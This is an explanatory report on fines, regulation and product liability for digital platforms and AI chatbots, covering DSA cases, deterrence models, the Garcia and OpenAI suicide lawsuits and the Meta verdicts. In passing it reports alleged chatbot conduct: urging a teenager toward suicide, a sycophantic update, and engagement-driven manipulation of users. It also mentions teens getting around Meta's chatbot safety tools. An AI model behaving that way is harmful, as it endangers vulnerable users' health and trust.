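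The settlement also came with a new order that required Facebook to set up a privacy committee on its board, submit to an outside assessor and have its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, certify compliance every quarter. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it left the company free to keep profiting from detailed tracking of its users.

Meta, as the company is now called, said in January 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019. It would have spent some of that anyway, but the order may well have cost the company more than the fine did. But in 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had also broken the new order, citing gaps that the outside assessor had found. The settlement's effect on users' privacy is hard to measure because European data protection law and Apple's limits on tracking changed the company's practices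 in the same period.

The fine on Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, was a thousand times smaller. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, reports that Italy's data protection authority fined the company €5 million in 2025 for inadequate age checks, an insufficient legal basis for processing users' data and a lack of transparency. The authority had ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023. That month, under regulatory pressure, Luka restricted Replika's romantic features, so the most visible change to the product came two years before the fine.

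Mills reports that some users grieved over the change in their companion, so an abrupt order can itself hurt people who have become attached to a chatbot. The age checks improved less, and the Italian authority still considered them deficient when it imposed the fine.

### Decisions under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to users' mental health. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission had issued three fines by July 2026. The table also includes the first case the Commission closed, which ended without a fine.

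| Company | Proceedings opened | Outcome | Subject | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | April 2024 | August 2024 | Rewards for watching videos and other tasks | None |
| X | December 2023 | December 2025 | Misleading check marks, advertising transparency, data for researchers | €120 million |
| Temu | October 2024 | May 2026 | Assessment of the risks from illegal products | €200 million |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | July 2026 | Assessment and reduction of the same kind of risks | €550 million |

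The TikTok case dealt most directly with commercial optimisation and forced the clearest design change. In April 2024 the company launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. On 22 April the Commission warned that it intended to suspend the rewards because TikTok had not assessed their addictive effect. TikTok suspended them itself within two days. It later promised to withdraw them permanently from the EU and not to launch a substitute, and the Commission made these promises binding 105 days after opening the case, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024).

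The rewards were new, however, and TikTok could remove them without changing its main product. Its videos still play one after another in an endless feed chosen for each user, and the cases against that design have moved much more slowly. The European Commission opened proceedings in February 2024 and took almost two years to reach a preliminary finding. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations among the features at issue.

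The Commission wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll and introduce effective breaks, including at night. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) estimates TikTok's turnover at more than €30 billion, so the maximum fine is more than €1.8 billion. In November the Commission added a preliminary finding that the feed can lead vulnerable users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

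Meta received a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook in July 2026 and could be fined up to $12 billion. The finding does not require Meta to change anything, although Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, describes the Commission as ordering the company to disable autoplay and infinite scroll. Meta can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. None of the three fines issued by July 2026 was for addictive design.

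A high maximum fine does not ensure that a company acts on a risk it already knows about. In a separate case on scam advertisements, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that Meta's first four annual risk assessments identified the problem but it remained largely unchanged. If the Commission confirms this preliminary finding, the duty to assess risk will have led to little improvement in this case.

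### Fines compared with orders

Penalties deter more effectively after an order to stop, because the authority already knows about the breach. The chance of a penalty for continuing is then close to 100%, so the penalty needs to be only slightly larger than the gain. Under the DSA, the Commission can charge a company that ignores a decision up to 5% of its average daily turnover for every day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €30 billion, that would be up to about €4.1 million a day. At that rate, the company would lose money by keeping a banned feature unless the feature earned more than €4.1 million a day.

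X's case shows how slowly a fine can lead to changes. X, xAI and Elon Musk challenged X's fine in the EU courts in February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026) reports that X proposed changes to its check marks in March. In July the Commission accepted a plan to improve access to advertising records and public data.

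X has until January 2027 to carry out that plan, about 37 months after the case began. An advisory board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit meant to check it. The Commission accepted it anyway after clarifying several points (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) records that the Commission combined the fine with an order to act and a threat of periodic payments. PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026) reports that the company had until 20 October 2026 to submit a plan. Combining a fine with an order makes sense because a company that is only ordered to stop keeps what it earned before the authority noticed,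 so it could try every profitable breach and stop only when told to. If the authority only imposes a fine, the company can still decide whether to change the product.

Orders, however, require more knowledge than fines do. An authority can easily tell a company to stop handing out points, but to make a chatbot less addictive, it would need to know which features cause dependence and what the company might replace them with.

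### Staff and independence

The chance of a penalty depends partly on how many people look for breaches. NHTSA's staff fell from 772 to about 555 in the first half of 2025, mostly because employees accepted offers to leave. If the chance of a penalty started at 10% and fell in the same proportion, to about 7%, the fine needed to deter a breach worth $100 million to a company would rise from $1 billion to $1.4 billion. The true effect could be smaller, since NHTSA can concentrate on the most dangerous cases, or larger if the specialists left. The agency's investigations were running years over their targets before the cuts.

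CPSC has lost much of its independence as well as staff. Congress set it up with up to five commissioners who serve fixed terms and whom the president could remove only for neglect or misconduct. In May 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members, and in July the Supreme Court let the removals stand while the legal dispute continued. By September only one commissioner was left. For 2026 the administration requested $135 million for CPSC's work, down from $151 million the year before and about as much as OpenAI takes in every 30 hours. It also proposed moving CPSC into the health department.

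A single commissioner can decide faster than five, and supporters of the change argue that an elected president should control the agencies that enforce the law. But a company with allies in the White House could expect fewer investigations than its rivals, which would lower p for that company alone.

European enforcement has started more slowly. EU countries had to name their AI Act authorities by August 2025, but many were late, and Niestadt lists these delays among the reasons for the Digital Omnibus. That package took effect in July 2026 and expanded the powers of the AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). With some exceptions, the AI Office now supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and AI built into the largest online platforms. National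 authorities, which may be small or newly formed, normally still supervise companion apps that run on another company's model.

Central enforcement stops companies from choosing the most lenient country, but it concentrates political pressure in one place. The European Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, whose government objects to European fines on American platforms. Leibniz-HBI's *EU Proceedings Against X* describes the Digital Services Act as less effective so far than it was designed to be, and attributes this to politics.

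A regulator can protect its budget by charging the companies it supervises. Under the DSA, platforms pay an annual fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. A fee with the same cap would raise nothing from a loss-making company such as OpenAI, however many people used its products, so a fee for AI companies should depend on revenue or number of users.

### Access to the evidence

Regulators can gather some evidence without a company's help. The case against Temu relied partly on an independent organisation's tests of products bought on the site, according to PPC Land's *EU hits Temu with €200M DSA fine over illegal product risk failures* (2026). An authority could test an AI toy in the same way. But it would need internal records to show that a company chose a harmful chatbot design because it increased use: which variants the company tested, which measure it used to choose between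 them, and what employees knew about the risks. It would also need access to old model versions, because an update may have removed the fault by the time a case begins.

Penalties for withholding evidence must therefore be high too. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion has used a prohibited manipulative technique. It can be fined up to €700 million for the breach, but only up to €100 million for misleading a national authority. Suppose also that honest answers would raise the chance of the larger fine from 10% to 80%. With fines at their maximum, the company can expect to pay €560 million on average if it answers honestly. If it lies, it can expect to pay only €170 million, even if the authority is certain to discover the lie and fine it, as long as the chance of proving the original breach stays at 10%. The rules for general-purpose models are better designed, because the maximum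 fine for refusing access to a model is the same as for breaking the other rules.

### Reputation and staff norms

Many companies obey the law even when breaking it would probably be profitable. Employees may refuse to build something harmful, and managers fear bad publicity. Becker allows for this by treating willingness to break the law as a separate influence on behaviour. Fines can weaken such motives. In an experiment at ten Israeli day-care centres, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) found that after six of the centres introduced a small fine for collecting children late, parents there did so more often. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price for extra care.

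Studies suggest that the damage to a company's reputation depends on whom it harms. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) found that American companies caught misstating their accounts lost more than seven times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. But when Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) studied companies that broke environmental rules, the fall in market value roughly matched the legal costs, with little sign of a separate loss from damaged reputation. Investors stop trusting a company that lies to them, while a polluter's customers often lose nothing. Harm to bystanders from an AI product is much like pollution in this respect, since the product's customers may lose nothing either.

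Staff norms also have a mixed record. Testers' doubts did not stop OpenAI from releasing a sycophantic update in April 2025, though a credible penalty might have strengthened their argument. The objection does hold against relying on large fines alone. Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues (2016) reviewed research on corporate crime and found little deterrent effect from punishment alone, but better results where regulators inspected companies consistently and combined several methods. Inspections make a penalty more likely and give employees who want to comply a regular opportunity to raise problems.

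## Lawsuits after harm

A regulator can fine a company only for breaking a rule, but a victim can sue over a dangerous product even if no rule covers it. The company's legal responsibility for such harm is called liability. Standards set requirements for every maker in advance, while a court decides after an injury whether a particular maker should pay for it.

### When liability works better than a standard

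*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, how likely the company is to be sued, and what each system costs to run.

Chatbot companies mostly know more about their products' risks than regulators do, because they have the logs and the A/B test results. This favours liability over regulation, since the prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to use that information before officials have worked out what a safe chatbot looks like. The argument is weaker for harms that take months to develop, because the company may not know about them either.

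The next two considerations weaken liability. If harm L occurs, the victims have a chance q of suing and winning, and the company has assets A, the company can expect to pay

q × min(L, A)

Suppose a start-up with $5 million in assets plans a feature that has a 2% chance of causing $100 million in harm. A $500,000 safeguard would remove the risk, and is worth buying because the expected harm is $2 million. But if the start-up has a 50% chance of being held liable when harm occurs, it expects to pay only 0.02 × 0.5 × $5 million, or $50,000, so it saves money by leaving the safeguard out. A company able to pay the full $100 million would expect to pay $1 million, so it would buy the safeguard.

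Many makers of companion apps are probably more like the start-up than like OpenAI. Lawsuits are also less likely when the harm is hard to connect to the chatbot. Parents who find months of messages on a dead child's phone know whom to blame. But a user who has slowly lost touch with friends may never suspect the chatbot.

Administrative cost is harder to judge. Courts cost money only when someone sues, whereas an agency has to pay inspectors even if every product is safe. But a single trial can cost millions, and several courts may have to examine the same chatbot.

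In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally best, because regulators lack information and companies escape some of their liability. A binding minimum standard is most needed for companies like a small chatbot developer that could never pay the damages for a death.

### What the victim has to prove

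American product cases usually involve three kinds of claim. In a design defect claim, the victim argues that the product's design was unreasonably dangerous. Many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design, such as a chatbot that stops a role-play when the user mentions suicide, would have reduced the risk. In a failure-to-warn claim, the victim argues that the company did not tell users about a risk it knew or should have known about. In a negligence claim, the victim argues that the company acted carelessly, for example when testing the product.

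In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed negligence as a formula. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability of harm P multiplied by its size L:

B < PL

The start-up's safeguard costs $500,000 and PL, the probability of harm times the loss, is $2 million, so a court could well find the start-up negligent. The victims would still collect at most $5 million.

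The victim must also prove that the product caused the harm, normally by showing that this is more likely than not. Statistics rarely settle the question for one person. If users are R times as likely as non-users to suffer a harm, and the product accounts for the whole difference, the chance that it caused a particular user's harm is

(R − 1) ÷ R

This exceeds 50% only if R is greater than 2. Chat logs can provide much more specific evidence, which is one reason the first chatbot lawsuits concerned deaths that followed long, recorded conversations.

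### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, was an early test of these claims. She sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which she accused of helping to develop the technology. Her central allegation, as summarised in The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025), was that Character Technologies' chatbots pushed Setzer to kill himself. She alleged that he withdrew from real life while exchanging sexualised messages with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. According to the complaint, the chatbot told him in its last messages that it loved him and urged him to come to it.

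The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, but on 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of it to continue, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). At this stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, so Conway did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death.

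Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. That distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot because its training determines what it says. A claim that the chatbot was too affectionate, for example, concerns both design and expression.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway replied that they had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and she was "not prepared" to treat them as speech at that stage. But she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive the output, according to a news report republished by Middle Tennessee State University. She dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress but let Garcia pursue product liability claims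 against the company, its founders and Google, Futurism reported.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free speech group FIRE, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory". AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she was wrong. The criticism has some merit because the First Amendment protects readers as well as writers, and people read a chatbot's answers for much the same reasons as they read other text. But even full protection for the output would not necessarily defeat a claim about missing age checks.

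The defendants had no automatic right to an immediate appeal. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no jury heard the evidence and no higher court reviewed the ruling, which other judges may follow or ignore.

### The cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 for design defects, failure to warn and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages without ending the conversations. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Raine had misused the product and broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

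Both accounts of the conversations could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give harmful answers in between. Whether the terms of use protect OpenAI may depend on whether it could have foreseen that a distressed teenager would ignore them.

Many similar cases have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners had already filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California's state courts when they added four on 14 October 2026. The courts have grouped many of these complaints into one coordinated proceeding. A proposed class action over the collection of children's data began in federal court on 13 October.

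The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI on 14 October. The lawsuits share lawyers and much of their text, but each attorney general filed in a court in their own state. With Florida's June lawsuit, nine state courts may consider many of the same claims. All eight attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

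The eight states' main allegation is that OpenAI deceptively presented ChatGPT as safe, for instance by rating the app 12+ or 13+, although it knew of dangers such as ChatGPT encouraging suicide and giving bad medical advice. They cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement. They also accuse it of using children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has added a separate count about tests of autonomous agents. OpenAI says that it has built strong protections for young users and that no system can be perfect. The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

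A deception claim is easier to prove in one respect, because the state can focus on whether OpenAI's statements misled people and does not have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death. But a company can avoid such claims in future by promising less, without making its chatbot any safer.

### The social media verdicts

The closest precedents are lawsuits against social media platforms. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what users post, so plaintiffs have sued over the platforms' design instead. The table shows the main results from 2026. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) is the source for the Los Angeles verdict.

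| Result | Basis | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles jury, March | Meta and YouTube designed their apps negligently and failed to warn; one plaintiff | $6 million | Both companies said they would appeal |
| New Mexico jury, March | Meta misled young users about risks | $375 million | Meta said it would appeal |
| New Mexico judge, August | Meta's platforms created a public nuisance | $567 million | Meta said it would appeal |
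| Settlement with 47 states, August | Claims about harm to children; no admission of wrongdoing | Up to about $17.1 billion | Subject to court approval when announced |

The New Mexico jury had to decide how many people under 18 used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or would not have used them if they had been. It decided on 75,000, equal to 38% of the state's monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in March 2024, and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each.

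Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the public nuisance claim without a jury. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as the right to clean air. Meta compared itself to a polluting factory to argue that a court should order only a clean-up. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and treated the harm to children as the pollution, because schools, hospitals and the police also had to deal with it.

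His *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) relies heavily on Meta's internal documents. A report showed that by 2018 Meta knew that features such as autoplay and endless scroll were "addictive-like". A 2019 test found that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to suspected groomers. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media.

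Ward's estimate is the weaker part of the evidence. He used a 2023 survey and adjusted for the other influences it recorded, but such a survey cannot rule out that unhappy teenagers use social media more. The estimate also covers social media in general, so Biedscheid relied partly on teachers and officials who described Instagram as the main source of trouble in schools to establish Meta's own contribution. Meta's experts testified that the research did not definitively prove a causal link, but Biedscheid found their approach too narrow.

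The survey also shows why a state may succeed where an individual would struggle. High school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less. Even if social media caused the whole difference, the chance that it caused a particular heavy user's symptoms would be 0.36 ÷ 1.36, or 26%. That is well below the "more likely than not" standard, although across a state it would amount to thousands of cases.

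### What Meta must change

The $567 million goes into a fund, with $420 million for treatment and most of the rest for screening and prevention. The state had asked for a 15-year programme, but Biedscheid allowed five years and reduced the amount because other companies share the blame.

For users under 18 in New Mexico, Meta must also:

- stop most push notifications at night and during school hours
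- hide "like" counts unless a parent agrees to show them
- limit use of Facebook and Instagram to 90 hours a month in total
- prevent romantic or sexualised conversations with its AI chatbots

The time limit averages three hours a day, so it affects only heavy users. The top 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day on the platform, or about 145 hours a month.

Biedscheid did not order changes to infinite scroll, autoplay or the recommendation algorithm, although he found they contributed to addictive use. He thought such an order might violate the First Amendment and Section 230, and that restricting Meta alone would damage its business while its competitors kept using such features. He left those features to legislators and regulators, who can set rules for the whole industry.

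His reasoning on chatbots could matter in the cases against OpenAI. He noted that Meta seemed surprised that teenagers did not use its chatbots as instructed, even though it had presented evidence of them getting around its safety tools. He found such misuse "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". California's courts do not have to follow him, but the Raines can make the same argument.

The order applies in only one state, and Meta has no deadline for introducing the new measures, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period will pause during an appeal, which could delay the changes for years.

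The settlement with 47 states goes much further and includes a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, according to ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). A separate agreement with Texas brings the potential total to about $18 billion. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that some observers doubt that a law or court order that imposed some of the same changes would survive a constitutional challenge. States therefore have a good reason to settle, because a company can agree to restrictions that a court might be unable to impose.

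In October, another New Mexico ruling ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for false statements about data privacy, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. Penalties counted per violation can reach billions of dollars, at least until an appeal court reviews them.

### How standards affect lawsuits

A lawsuit is easier to win if the defendant broke a mandatory standard. In many American states, the violation counts as negligence in itself if the standard exists to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm they suffered. In others, it is evidence of negligence. Biedscheid similarly treated the 75,000 violations the jury found as support for his finding that Meta had acted unreasonably.

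Following a standard is usually only a partial defence. Under the Vehicle Safety Act, a carmaker that meets every federal standard can still be liable for a dangerous design. A jury may treat compliance as a sign of care, but it may also decide that meeting the minimum standard was not enough. Texas gives companies more protection by presuming that a maker is not liable if it followed a mandatory federal standard covering the risk. The victim can overcome this presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the maker withheld information from the regulator.

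A federal standard can also block a state claim completely, which lawyers call preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a 1987 car was defective because it had no driver's air bag. Federal rules at the time deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices, and the lawsuit would have removed that choice. But in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the court allowed a claim over a lap-only belt, because preserving the carmaker's choice was not an important aim of the federal rule that applied.

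The Supreme Court has barred most state claims over the design of medical devices that passed the FDA's full approval process, but not claims over devices that the FDA cleared because they resembled an existing one. Most AI medical devices are cleared this way, so their makers can generally still be sued.

Companies argue that complying with a safety standard should protect them from liability, because they cannot plan if a jury may later demand more than the regulator did. This argument is reasonable when they have met a demanding performance standard that covers the specific harm. It is much weaker when they have met a process standard, which does not set a result. No federal safety standard for general chatbots exists, so OpenAI cannot yet use this defence. If Congress passed a weak standard that overrode state law, injured users could lose claims they have today.

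### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in October 2024. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older products. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but they do not have to prove negligence.

The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems that run on a company's servers, as a product. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Its preamble also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, so European courts may have the same difficulty as Conway in separating a chatbot's design from its words.

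Victims can claim for death and physical injury, and for "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. Depression diagnosed by a doctor could qualify, but loneliness or excessive use alone would not. The directive also covers damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover discrimination, so a job applicant rejected by biased software would have to rely on other laws.

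A victim who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage

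If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a causal link or both, the court must also presume them if the victim shows that they are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

The second presumption depends on mandatory standards. Few specific safety requirements apply to ordinary chatbots, so people harmed by a chatbot will probably rely more on disclosure and the presumption for complex cases.

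The directive suits products that change after release. A company normally escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist at release, but not if the defect came from an update under the company's control or from the lack of a necessary safety update. A court may still have to decide whether the new rules cover a chatbot launched before December 2026 and updated afterwards.

National legislatures have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. If a country is late, victims there cannot normally rely on the directive itself against a private company, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

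### Secrecy, delay and harms that nobody sues over

A trial can reveal what a company knew, as New Mexico's case did when it put years of Meta's internal research on the public record, but a settlement can keep such evidence private. The Garcia case settled before any trial, and Meta's deal with the 47 states ended a trial before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified. Victims often have good reasons to settle, since they avoid the risk of losing and the distress of a trial. States could protect the public's interest by settling only if the company releases its safety research.

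Courts are also slow. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 and won its final judgment 32 months later, with the appeal still to come. That was eight years after the internal report on addictive features. The Garcia settlement came in the same month that California's first companion chatbot law took effect, so litigation was no faster than legislation in that case, and it set no rule for other companies.

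Some companies change their products as soon as someone sues, which makes the delay less serious. Biedscheid found that Meta had significantly improved its protections for teenagers during the case. But companies have more reason to fix harms that lead to lawsuits than harms that don't.

Widely spread harms rarely lead to lawsuits. If a chatbot's bad advice costs each of 100 million users $20, the total is $2 billion, but nobody will hire a lawyer to recover $20. A class action can combine such claims, although many companies' terms of use require customers to go to individual arbitration. An attorney general can sue on behalf of a whole state, and the October complaints against OpenAI include poor tax advice and harm to critical thinking. A court could calculate damages for the tax advice, but would struggle to do so for a gradual loss of critical thinking.

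## Acting before the evidence is complete

Legislators can act before anyone is injured, but they then know less about the harm they want to prevent. David Collingridge set out this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and policy researchers now call it Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they cannot know enough about its harmful effects to justify the change. By the time those effects are clear, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge gives the example of an early British royal commission on cars, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

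### What an overnight update cannot change

The second half of the dilemma doesn't seem to apply to software. Rebuilding a city that depends on cars takes decades, but a chatbot company can replace its model in a day.

Users' habits change slowly. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and withdrew GPT-4o. Users who had become attached to the older model protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. It did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026, when only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

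Business models are also hard to change. If features that keep people talking bring in 30% of a company's revenue, the company will resist removing them, even if an engineer could switch them off in an afternoon. TikTok quickly gave up its new rewards programme under pressure from the European Commission, but it still runs its endless feed, which earns far more.

Other organisations come to depend on the product too. A school may redesign its homework around a chatbot, and a small company may build a companion app on someone else's model. Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to correct later. Regulators could require companies to keep an earlier version ready for use and to warn users before changing a companion's personality. California's decision to turn off long-term memory by default for children may also help, because a chatbot that remembers years of conversations is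 harder to leave.

### Economic models of when to act

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can switch to a more productive technology, one sector at a time. The technology may turn out to be disastrous, and a sector that has adopted it may then be unable to switch back. They find that a sector should adopt it only when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − N)/(ρ − g_N)]

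N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, and D is the yearly damage after a disaster. μ is the probability that a disaster will come, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. ρ is the discount rate, and g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the two technologies. The left side is the gain from adopting now, and the right side is the expected loss from being unable to switch back.

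Suppose the old technology produces 100 a year and grows at 1%, while the new one produces 110 and grows at 3%. The discount rate is 5%, the chance of disaster is 50%, the arrival rate is 10% a year, and the damage would be twice the new technology's output. If the chance of getting stuck with the new technology is 1%, the expected loss is 4 and the gain is 10, so the sector should adopt at once. If that chance is 10%, the expected loss is 40, and the sector should wait until almost eight years have passed without a disaster.

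Faster progress can lengthen the wait, because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities and a few years' delay is a relatively small loss when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In this example, the wait rises to nearly ten years if the new technology grows by 4% a year instead of 3%.

The result depends on how people learn about the risk. In the main model, the probability of disaster falls as years pass without one, regardless of how many sectors use the technology. In the example, it falls from 50% to 27% after ten years. Gans (2024) considers what happens if regulators learn from actual use instead. Faster adoption then reveals harm sooner, and the case for it is stronger if people can easily stop using the technology.

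Both approaches assume that somebody is looking for harm. If society notices only one disaster in five, ten years without a noticed disaster should lower the probability from 50% to just 47%. Before the April 2025 sycophancy episode, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it learned little about that risk from millions of extra users. Gans's argument for speed is therefore strongest for products whose makers measure harm and publish the results.

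Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly if they pay for only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If such taxes are impractical, a government can still help by banning the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk has fallen. The temporary bans on AI toys in California and New York follow similar reasoning.

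A tax on harm may fail if the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk. Suppose a product would earn $50 million, and the regulator sees a 10% chance that it will do $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so the regulator would not want it released. A developer who puts the chance at 1% expects to pay only $10 million in tax and releases it anyway. The regulator could set a higher tax if it knew what the developer believed, but it cannot observe that.

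In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles therefore propose a two-stage decision. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a supervised trial, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the product. In their model, this gives the best outcome for society. In a 2023 version, Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough alone. Testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome if tests were cheap, even when developers could not pay for all the harm.

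### What early rules can get wrong

If legislators write a rule too soon, they may lock in their mistakes. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on advanced AI, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with fewer calculations, those models would fall outside the law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a power for officials to raise the thresholds but does not mention one to lower them.

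Early rules can also protect large companies from competition. A $5 million safety assessment costs a company with sales of $10 billion 0.05% of its revenue, but costs a company with sales of $10 million half. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) estimated that the EU's data protection law drove about a third of the apps from Google's store and halved the number of new ones. Some may have been bad for their users' privacy, but others were probably useful. The sponsors of an earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, recognised this danger and wrote that new requirements should not bar new entrants.

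Large companies also have more say over what early rules contain. Anthropic circulated its own draft of a federal AI bill in Congress, and the draft leaked in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it could make stopping a dangerous model harder than it is today.

Waiting still leaves companies uncertain, however. Gans cites a finding by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after companies faced a possible extension of product liability. Those companies did not know what courts would hold them responsible for, and chatbot makers are in much the same position. A clear rule could make investment easier, as long as it is a performance standard.

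### Approval before sale

American drug law shows what early control can achieve and how long it can delay a product. A company that wants to sell a new drug usually tests it on animals, then on a small group of people, and then on larger groups of patients. It must give the FDA substantial evidence that the drug works and show that it is safe for its intended use. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues (2016) put the average time from the first human test to approval at about eight years. The trials take up most of that time. The FDA aims to review a standard application for a new active ingredient within ten months of accepting it, and an urgent one within six.

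The best-known success of acting on incomplete evidence is the FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, would not approve it without better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, most of them in countries that had allowed its sale. In 1962 Congress responded to the disaster by requiring proof that drugs work. Sam Peltzman (1973) concluded that this requirement more than halved the number of new drugs. New drugs also became scarcer in other countries, so the law was probably not the only cause, but some patients surely went without a treatment that would have helped them.

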